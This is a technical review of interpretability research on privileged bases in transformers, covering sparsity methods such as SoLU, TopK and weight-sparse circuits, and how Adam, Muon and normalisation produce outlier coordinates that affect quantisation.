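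So the architecture contributes little to the residual stream's preference for its native axes at the start, and training produces most of it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the preference might come indirectly from the MLP layers, where the nonlinearity acts on single neurons. If a few MLP neurons supply most of what a residual coordinate receives, the coordinate could have similar selectivity to those neurons. The researchers also name the Adam optimiser as a possible source. Training transformers with Adam, but with an MLP activation function that treats all directions alike, could separate the two explanations by showing whether the preference survives.

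## Experiments that add sparsity during training

A ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis, but features don't have to align with it. Several groups have tried to align features with neurons by encouraging sparsity during training, through the training loss, the activation function or a limit on the weights. If this works, researchers can interpret the neurons directly instead of fitting a sparse autoencoder afterwards.

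### Penalties, hard limits and sparse weights

An L1 penalty discourages activity but doesn't limit how many units can be active. TopK imposes a hard limit by keeping the $K$ largest activations in a layer for each input and setting the rest to zero. Weight sparsity instead limits the connections by holding most weights at exactly zero. Suppose a layer has two units, and the next layer has to read a variable with the value 4 from them. One unit can represent the variable alone, or the variable can be spread evenly over both.

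| | One unit | Turned 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (4, 0) | (2.83, 2.83) |
| L1 cost | 4 | 5.66 |
| Activations after TopK with $K = 1$ | (4, 0) | (2.83, 0) |
| Weights that read the value without TopK | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Non-zero weights | 1 | 2 |

All three favour the first column, but only TopK is part of the network's computation, so only TopK privileges the axes in the architectural sense. When TopK follows a ReLU, the earlier proof about rotations still holds, because TopK outputs the zero vector only if the ReLU already did. TopK is also stricter than ReLU. If each unit is rescaled by its own positive factor before a ReLU, the next layer can undo the rescaling, but after TopK it may not be able to. With $K = 1$, the activations (3, 2) become (3, 0). If we first double the second unit, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the next layer cannot recover the 3.

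L1 penalties and sparse weights privilege axes only through training. In a layer without a nonlinearity, the weights on either side can still compensate for any rotation of the activations. The L1 penalty acts directly on the activations, while sparse weights affect the axes at both ends of each connection and make activations sparse only as a side effect.

None of the three directly limits how many features a neuron responds to. TopK with $K = 8$ allows eight active neurons per input, but the same neuron can respond to French text in one input and to digits in another. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether neurons become monosemantic.

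### Softmax linear units

The first large experiment of this kind in language models used the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which shrinks activity spread over many neurons. It adds no term to the loss and imposes no hard limit. Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like standard ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Performance dropped more in larger models.

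Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this drop in performance. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, and compared each with a standard transformer trained with the same settings. Every SoLU model performed like a standard model within 5 percent of its size. Results on other language tasks were also similar overall, though SoLU did better at arithmetic and worse on trivia questions. Training slowed by less than 1 percent.

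Some of the researchers rated the interpretability of 60 random neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they had one or two minutes to look at about 20 text passages that strongly activated it and find an explanation. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category covered at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

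In models of up to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35 percent in the standard models. At 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. With 60 neurons per model, that is about 25 neurons against 20, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer than two minutes to understand, but they didn't test this.

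"Softmax Linear Units" tested whether the extra LayerNorm contributed to the improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so the activation function seems to account for only part of the gain.

The LayerNorm also complicated the ratings, because the raters looked at activations before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives them after it. Since the LayerNorm can undo SoLU's shrinking, a feature spread over many neurons could look negligible to the raters and still affect the output.

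One of the researchers checked this with a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the sorting wasn't blind, but the result is what one would expect if spread-out features were passing through.

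Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the rating method. It shows whether a neuron is monosemantic when strongly active, but further experiments made them doubt that this is good evidence about its weaker activations. The doubt is especially serious for SoLU because it increases the contrast between strong and weak activations.

### Equally good networks with different neurons

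Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing only the solution that training finds, whereas SoLU changed the function that the network computes. Their main task had 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the features from them.

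Because the features were known, the researchers could score every neuron exactly. They activated one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)},$$

where $h_i(F_j)$ is the response of neuron $i$ to feature $j$ alone. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to ten features scores 0.1. The threshold for calling a neuron monosemantic was 0.999.

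Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but their neurons responded to the features very differently. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The loss therefore did not favor either arrangement.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold, which helps filter out interference between the overlapping compressed features. If the features' directions are random unit vectors in the 64-dimensional input, a typical pair has a dot product of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{64} = \pm 0.125$. Seven other active features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, would then change a neuron's input by about 0.19. A negative bias of a few tenths removes most of this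 interference but still lets through a strong signal from the neuron's own feature.

Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. They started the biases near $-1$, low enough that no neuron activated at first. The network couldn't learn in that state, so they used weight decay to raise the biases gradually until neurons began to activate, then removed the decay for the second half of training. Networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with slightly lower loss than before. The method worked about as well as penalising activity directly.

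A negative starting bias was less reliable when the network had to compute absolute values, and it had to be combined with a high learning rate or less weight decay. Even in the most monosemantic networks on the main task, about 64 neurons, equal to the number of inputs, still responded to most features. These neurons mainly adjusted the confidence of the network's output.

Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic, but it also increased the compute needed to run them, which was the larger drawback. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this compute with sparsity, but their simple attempts raised the loss considerably.

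### How an L1 penalty can leave neurons polysemantic

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that an L1 penalty may not favour a monosemantic solution over a polysemantic one with the same loss, even when the layer has at least as many neurons as features. Features can start out closest to the same neuron by chance, and the penalty can then keep them there. The researchers call this incidental polysemanticity. They established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

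A small network shows how it can happen. Suppose exactly one feature is present at a time, with strength 1, and feature $i$ produces the hidden activations $W_i$. The hidden layer is linear, so activations can be positive or negative. The network reads out feature $j$ as $\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$, which should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for all others. With an L1 penalty on the hidden layer, the loss for feature $i$ is

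$$\big(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert_1.$$

Start with one feature and ignore the others. Gradient descent changes its weight on neuron $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{dW_{ik}}{dt} = 4\big(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\big) W_{ik} - \lambda\, \text{sign}(W_{ik}).$$

The first term grows each weight in proportion to its size, and the second shrinks all weights by an equal amount. A weight therefore grows only if its size exceeds $\lambda / \big[4(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\big]$, a threshold that rises as the feature's norm $\lVert W_i \rVert$ approaches 1.

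Suppose $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature has weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on two neurons. The threshold starts at 0.17, so both weights grow. By the time they reach roughly 0.74 and 0.54, the threshold has risen to about 0.6, which is above the smaller weight. That weight then shrinks towards zero, and the larger one settles near 0.95. The penalty has aligned the feature with a single neuron, but the small difference between the starting weights determined which one.

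A second feature may have its largest starting weight on the same neuron. If both weights are positive, or both negative, each feature activates the other's output. This error can push one of the features to another neuron, provided that the feature still has a large enough weight on that neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, $W_i \cdot W_j$ is negative and the output ReLU removes it. One feature then uses the neuron's positive values and the other uses its negative values, and no error separates them.

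The penalty also doesn't separate features that share a neuron. Each feature adds $0.95\lambda$ to the loss whether it shares a neuron or has its own, so both arrangements have exactly the same loss. The penalty even prevents the second feature from moving gradually to an unused neuron. Giving it a weight of 0.01 there adds 0.004 to the penalty but reduces the reconstruction error by only about 0.00002, so gradient descent returns the new weight to zero.

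We can estimate how often this happens if each feature settles on the neuron where it has its largest starting weight. Among $m$ neurons, a given pair of features chooses the same one with probability $1/m$, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. With $n$ features, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron without interference is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

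For 100 features, this gives about 25 pairs when there are 100 neurons and 2.5 when there are 1,000. Such accidents are rare only when there are far more neurons than features.

This example depends on negative activations, so two features can't share a ReLU neuron in quite this way. In either case, though, the L1 penalty is no larger when features share a neuron, whereas a penalty on squared activity in a non-negative layer is larger. A polysemantic neuron in a network trained with L1 therefore doesn't prove that the network had too few neurons.

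### TopK neurons in the Sparse Transformer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) put a hard limit on how many MLP neurons can be active for each token in a small language model. The model has five layers and a residual stream with 256 coordinates, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Its MLP layers apply a ReLU and then TopK. In the main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active for any token.

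Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability with AutoInterp, an automated test. GPT-4o-mini was given the passages that activated a neuron most and wrote a description. It then tried to distinguish ten new passages that activated the neuron from ten that didn't, using only this description. The score is the average accuracy over 100 random neurons, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
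|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the Sparse Transformer | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The dense model of equal width is the most informative comparison, because it differs from the TopK model only in lacking TopK. Width may help a little by itself, but most of the improvement comes from TopK's limit on active neurons. The confidence intervals don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs, since all the models used the same random seed.

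AutoInterp covers more of a neuron's range than the SoLU ratings did because the new passages include weaker activations, although the researchers still sampled strong ones more often. The weaker activations matter because a neuron can respond to different things at different strengths. In one of the paper's published examples, a neuron in the fourth layer responds most to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At a tenth of its maximum, it also responds to words such as "that" and "it" in sentences with no such surprise. TopK removes the weakest activations for each input, but the remaining ones may still differ in meaning.

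The main cost is again width. The Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models, the loss was close to

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256. According to this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a route to larger interpretable models, but the formula comes from five-layer models of children's stories. TopK also doesn't save all the computation for inactive neurons, because the model must calculate their inputs to find the eight largest.

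They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, without TopK, to reproduce the output of one of the model's sparse 8,192-neuron layers. Describing 80 percent of a dense neuron's association with the original neurons took about 150 of them. One dense neuron combined four original neurons that responded to unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time. This fits the idea that superposition compresses a larger sparse network into a smaller one. But the dense layer was narrower and also lacked TopK, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed to the mixing.

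Hard limits can also leave neurons unused. A neuron outside the top $K$ receives no gradient, so one that never enters the top $K$ never learns. Korznikov and colleagues restarted inactive neurons every 1,000 steps, and only 3.5 percent of those in the main model remained dead. With twice the width and the same $K$, 22.9 percent remained dead.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSRv2*, had a more severe version of this problem when they trained sparse embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts or images for search. With only two active entries per vector, more than 80 percent of the neurons were dead, even with the usual remedies. Starting with 64 active entries and gradually reducing the number over the first 70 percent of training helped substantially, and their full method reduced the share of dead neurons to about 20 percent. They measured accuracy and efficiency but did not test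 whether people could interpret the neurons, so their results don't show whether training under a hard limit on active entries produces monosemantic neurons.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied the sparsity limit to connections instead of activations. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

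Limiting the number of non-zero weights discourages a network from spreading a concept over many coordinates. Suppose one neuron writes a concept to the residual stream and three others read it. This takes four weights if the concept occupies one coordinate, but 40 if it is spread over ten. The researchers could also widen the network by adding neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed.

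Unlike a penalty on MLP activations, sparse weights also affect the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would make the sparse matrices that read from it and write to it dense, which would exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the stream's activations rose as they made the weights sparser.

These models had sparse activations as well as sparse weights. They kept only the largest quarter of activations, by absolute value, at each point where a layer computes something or reads from or writes to the residual stream. When the researchers varied the two limits separately, some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

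The interpretability score was the size of circuits rather than the clarity of single neurons. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. At any level of accuracy, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with similar training loss.

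The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects a single or double opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they don't serve this task alone.

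Some units in these circuits were monosemantic on all the training data, but others were not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models, with thousands of neurons per layer instead of millions, were too narrow to avoid it.

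Sparser weights also didn't improve every measure of interpretability. The researchers restricted each unit in a circuit to two values to test whether its exact activation mattered. This restriction tended to work better in models with more non-zero weights, although the results were noisy. Longer training reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed one coordinate of the sparse model's activations and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to close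 a double-quoted string with a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

The researchers also compared their hard limit with a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. The penalty gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often drove all of a network's weights to zero, which stopped learning, so the researchers had to set a minimum number of non-zero weights.

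### Whether small circuits describe the model

A small circuit is good evidence of interpretable axes only if the full model uses it. A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits, clearly so in two of three language tasks, but that the search for circuits could produce misleading ones.

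One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95 percent accurate. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten units. In other cases, a unit distinguished male from female names in the circuit but did something different in the full model.

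The search can also find a circuit that solves the task differently from the full model. In one experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search used only sentences in which the two people's genders differed, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely when the genders matched, whereas the full model chose correctly for 81 percent of those sentences.

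The replication set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Its author chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to training with sparse weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tries to explain individual weights over the full range of training data, which avoids having to choose a task.

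Korznikov and colleagues also set unused neurons to zero when they looked for circuits in the Sparse Transformer. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the correct next word at least 95 percent of its original probability, with a median of 12. In one case, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the model still gave the word about 90 percent of its original probability, so it must have had other ways to reach the same answer.

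Small circuits don't require sparse training. Arora and colleagues found subject-verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, that were as small and as faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. This result covers only one behaviour, so it doesn't show that a typical neuron in a dense model is monosemantic. Researchers still need to test directly what a circuit's neurons respond to, because they can't infer it from the circuit's size.

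## Why some coordinates of the residual stream stand out

The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, but a few coordinates take very large values in trained models. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports values up to 20 times larger than those in other coordinates. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 of these outliers across the layers, all in the same six coordinates.

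Dettmers and colleagues were studying quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme has 127 steps on each side of zero, and the largest value sets the size of a step. If that value is 60, each step is about 0.47 wide, and any value within about 0.24 of zero is rounded to zero. The researchers avoided this by keeping the outlier coordinates in 16 bits. They also found outliers in models from three different software frameworks, so a bug in one of them is an unlikely explanation.

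A model may well need a large component in its residual stream, but that doesn't explain why the component lies along a coordinate axis. If a vector of length 60 pointed in a random direction in a 1,280-dimensional space, each coordinate would typically have a magnitude of only about $60/\sqrt{1280} \approx 1.7$.

### What the kurtosis test can detect

The kurtosis test of Elhage and colleagues compares the entries of an activation vector with a Gaussian, because an arbitrary basis should give a kurtosis of 3. To see how far from 3 it can get, put a vector's entire length $L$ on one of $d$ axes. Ignoring the small mean of the entries,

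$$\text{kurtosis} \approx \frac{L^4/d}{(L^2/d)^2} = d.$$

A random rotation turns this into $Lq$, where $q$ is a random unit vector. The average of $q_i^4$ is $3/[d(d+2)]$, so the kurtosis becomes

$$\frac{3/[d(d+2)]}{(1/d)^2} = \frac{3d}{d+2}.$$

With 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis falls from nearly 1,280 to just under 3, although the vector's length is the same.

A single coordinate can dominate the kurtosis. Suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one has the value 60. The kurtosis is then about 700, even though all the other axes could be arbitrary. A high kurtosis is good evidence that at least one axis is special, but it doesn't show how many are.

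### Rotating the stream after and during training

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6.

They first tested LayerNorm, the only operation on the stream that depends on its axes. They removed its mean subtraction and gave all coordinates one learned scale instead of separate ones. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found outliers with every type of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned scales.

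Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. A network might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the trained model's residual stream and adjusted the weights to match. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between random seeds. The trained model therefore works about as well when its large values are spread over all the coordinates.

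Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained a model with a fixed rotation $R$ built into it. Each layer rotates the stream before its computation $f$ and rotates the result back:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + R^\top f(Rx).$$

This "shared rotation" model reached the same loss as the baseline. The kurtosis of its residual stream was almost exactly 3, but the rotated vectors entering the MLP layers were as heavy-tailed as in the baseline.

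Substituting $y = Rx$ shows why, because it turns the equation into $y_{\text{new}} = y + f(y)$, which is the ordinary network. If the embeddings and the output matrix use the same rotation, the two models should learn the same thing except for differences in rounding. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of rounding in the stream. The outliers still formed along the axes of the weight matrices, even though every coordinate of the stream now mixed large and small values.

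In the last experiment, every read and every write had its own random rotation, so no single change of variables could remove the rotations. The model's stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, and the vectors inside its layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Large outliers apparently arise only when many layers share the same axes. This model, too, matched the baseline's loss, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment is more a side effect of training than something the network needs.

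These results pointed to a process that acts on the axes of the weight matrices during training. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, was the strongest remaining candidate, but the researchers had identified it by elimination and said they couldn't rule out another cause.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and changes the weight by

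$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step, after the standard correction for averages that start at zero, $m = g$ and $\sqrt{v} = |g|$. Every weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly $\eta$, however large or small that gradient is.

If two weights have the gradient $(1, 0.1)$, the same gradient is $(0.78, -0.64)$ in axes turned by 45 degrees. The table shows the first step in units of $\eta$.

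| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step computed in the original axes | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, −1) |
| Step computed in the turned axes | (−0.78, 0.64) | (−1, 1) |
| That second step, converted to the original axes | (−1, −0.1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step in the original axes and the rotated ones. Adam moves both weights equally if it works in the original axes, but only the first weight if it works in the rotated axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces this to Adam squaring each gradient entry, which gives a different result before and after a rotation. Only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs leave Adam's behaviour unchanged.

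Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56 percent. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) makes the same argument for rotations of the residual stream.

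One possible reason Adam would make a coordinate large is that it favours weak but steady gradients when they lie along an axis. Suppose the first weight's gradient is always 0.01 and the second's is 1 or −1 at random. Adam divides the first gradient by its typical size, so the first weight moves by the full learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both gradients are mostly noise. Adam then divides the steady part by the size of the noise, so the average movement in the steady direction falls to about $0.014\eta$ per step, some 70 times slower.

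Real gradients are more complicated than this, but *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a pattern consistent with this explanation. In transformers with outliers, the largest weights belonged to the outlier coordinates, so the optimiser must have given those weights unusually large updates.

Adam also seems to benefit from the axes in which a network stores its weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found the same for a model of almost that size. These results are consistent with the unchanged loss in the 2023 experiments, because those experiments rotated only the vectors passing between the stream and the layers, whereas rotating the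 whole parameter space mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network.

### Training with other optimisers

The most direct test is to train the same model once with Adam and once using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100 under Adam but stays near 0 under SGD. Both versions reach the same loss, although SGD takes about 16 times as many steps.

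This is strong evidence that the optimiser matters, at least in a small model. But gradient descent differs from Adam in more than its treatment of the axes, because it also doesn't adapt its step sizes. A more specific test is to keep Adam's adaptive steps and change only the axes used to compute them. *From Attention to Activation* proposes an optimiser, OrthoAdam, that does this with a rotation. OrthoAdam practically eliminated the outliers.

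He et al. got a similar result with SOAP, which runs Adam in axes derived from the gradients. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's squared activation over many tokens. It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to $d$, so its values aren't comparable with those above. In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing Adam with SOAP reduced this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 15.40 to 14.80. After 8-bit quantisation, perplexity was 59.0 with Adam and 16.43 with SOAP.

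The architecture matters too. He et al. designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers, and under the same Adam settings its kurtosis was 12.0 instead of 61.4. This is compatible with the finding that LayerNorm isn't the cause, because a normalisation that treats all axes alike can still encourage a large component in the stream, even if it can't determine which axis that component lies on.

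An identity in their paper helps to separate these two effects. Scale the activations so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $C_{ij}$ be the product of coordinates $i$ and $j$, averaged over $n$ tokens. Then

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_i C_{ii}^2 + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{dn^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2,$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the activation vector of token $\alpha$. The first term is their kurtosis. The right-hand side contains only dot products between tokens, so a rotation cannot change it. It is large when different tokens have similar vectors.

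If every token has the same vector, the right-hand side of the identity equals $d$. The kurtosis is also $d$ if that vector lies along one axis. If the vector is spread evenly over the coordinates, the kurtosis is only 1 and the second term is $d - 1$. In one of the 1.2-billion-parameter models studied by He and colleagues, the average similarity between token vectors peaked above 0.8 in the layer with the worst outliers. They suggest that normalisation and Adam interact to produce extreme outliers. The identity fits that view, because the architecture can influence how similar the tokens are, while the optimiser influences the direction of their common component.

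Increasing $\epsilon$, which makes the optimiser less adaptive, or lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers in their experiments. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) confirms the effect of the learning rate for several optimisers. For each one, raising the learning rate increased the ratio of the largest to the median activation.

### Pretraining a model without outliers

Muon, a newer optimiser, has no preferred axes for the matrices it trains. It factors the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the update, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. In *Beyond Outliers*, Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation.

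Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with two changes to the architecture. One gives each normalisation layer a single learned scale. The other adds a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output, to spread out any outliers that form in the embeddings. They needed the matrices because they still trained the embeddings with Adam, which was faster. The table compares models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens of training.

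| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | about 10,000 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 | about 800,000 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, single scale | 66.69 | 44.2 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, embedding matrices | 703.23 | 114.6 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 19.6 |

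Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings barely reduced the kurtosis. Replacing it in the embeddings too reduced the kurtosis much more, but still left it far above 0. The normalisation layers may cause some of the remaining kurtosis, since they scale each coordinate separately. The 2023 experiment showed that switching to a single scale isn't enough under Adam. Park and colleagues' table doesn't include a model that uses both Muon throughout and a single scale, which would be the best test of whether Adam and the separate scales fully explain the kurtosis.

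*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) argues that the optimiser's effect has to be separated from the architecture's. The combined method does show that large language models don't have to develop outliers. Park and colleagues used it to train a model on a trillion tokens, and the model's kurtosis stayed low throughout.

The table also shows that kurtosis predicts only imperfectly how well a model withstands quantisation. Training all parameters with Muon gave much lower kurtosis than training the embeddings with Adam and the rest with Muon, but far worse perplexity at 4 bits. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in kurtosis between models optimised with Adam and with Muon. The Muon model had lower kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on another, where it still withstood quantisation better.

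Massive activations are extreme values that appear in fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token or at punctuation that separates parts of a text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) tracks their growth during training and interprets it as further evidence that the optimiser, Adam, is the source of the alignment.

### What the large coordinates do

Even if Adam determines where the large values appear, the model may still use them. When Dettmers and colleagues set at most seven outlier coordinates to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent when they removed seven random coordinates.

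A coordinate can be this important without carrying much information about the text. In the earlier example, one value of 60 among 1,279 ordinary ones raises the vector's root mean square from 1 to 1.95. Normalisation divides by this number, so the outlier roughly halves every other coordinate. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use persistently large coordinates, which it calls residual sinks, for this kind of rescaling. In the language model Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 was consistently larger than the others across tokens, even though the model had no prominent massive activations.

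Other large coordinates are more closely related to the text. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outliers in BERT, an older language model, to how often tokens occur in the training data. Removing one or two of these outliers made the model less accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that outliers in the last layer can help a model predict common tokens.

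Massive activations also seem to persist when the architecture changes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected part of the residual stream for reading out their answers. Massive activations formed again inside that part, and pressure to keep it sparse made them stronger. This weakens the idea that they arise only because the residual stream is used for too many purposes. Adam may still help align them with the axes, since the experiment didn't change the optimiser.

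Massive activations often accompany attention sinks, in which attention heads concentrate on an uninformative token, usually the first. Some researchers have proposed that the sinks cause the massive activations. However, attention sinks can occur without outliers, as they did in Park and colleagues' outlier-free model, where the large query and key values were spread over many coordinates.

Rescaling doesn't require a coordinate axis either, since a large component affects normalisation equally in any direction. Quantisation methods take advantage of this by rotating the activations. With 4 bits and seven steps on each side of zero, an outlier of 60 makes each step 8.6 wide, so nearly all the ordinary values in the earlier example round to zero. After a random rotation, the largest entry would typically be between 6 and 7, and each step would be less than 1 wide.

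The effect is just as large in a real model. At 4 bits, Park and colleagues' Adam-trained model had a perplexity of 14,475.51 with simple rounding. QuaRot, which rotates the model before quantising it, reduced this to 16.62, and SpinQuant, which learns its rotations, reduced it to 14.94. For the model trained to avoid outliers, the corresponding figures were 45.92, 14.38 and 13.66. Rotation therefore removes most, but not all, of the disadvantage of Adam's outliers.

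Rotation is less effective for MLP activations. *SmoothRot* (2025) reports values above 1,000 just before the projection back to the residual stream. A rotation that spread a value of 1,000 evenly over 10,000 hidden units would still add 10 to each. SmoothRot therefore rescales individual units as well as rotating them. These outliers lie on axes that the nonlinearity already privileges, so they aren't evidence about the axes of the residual stream.

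A coordinate's size is also a poor guide to whether it is interpretable. A coordinate can be very large because it sets the scale of the vector, and one of ordinary size could track a grammatical feature while having little effect on kurtosis.

### Directions that depend on the prediction

In an August 2026 forum post, Guda argues that a residual stream can have privileged directions that aren't fixed coordinates. The method takes the output matrix's direction for the token the model is about to predict, removes it from the activations, and sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts.

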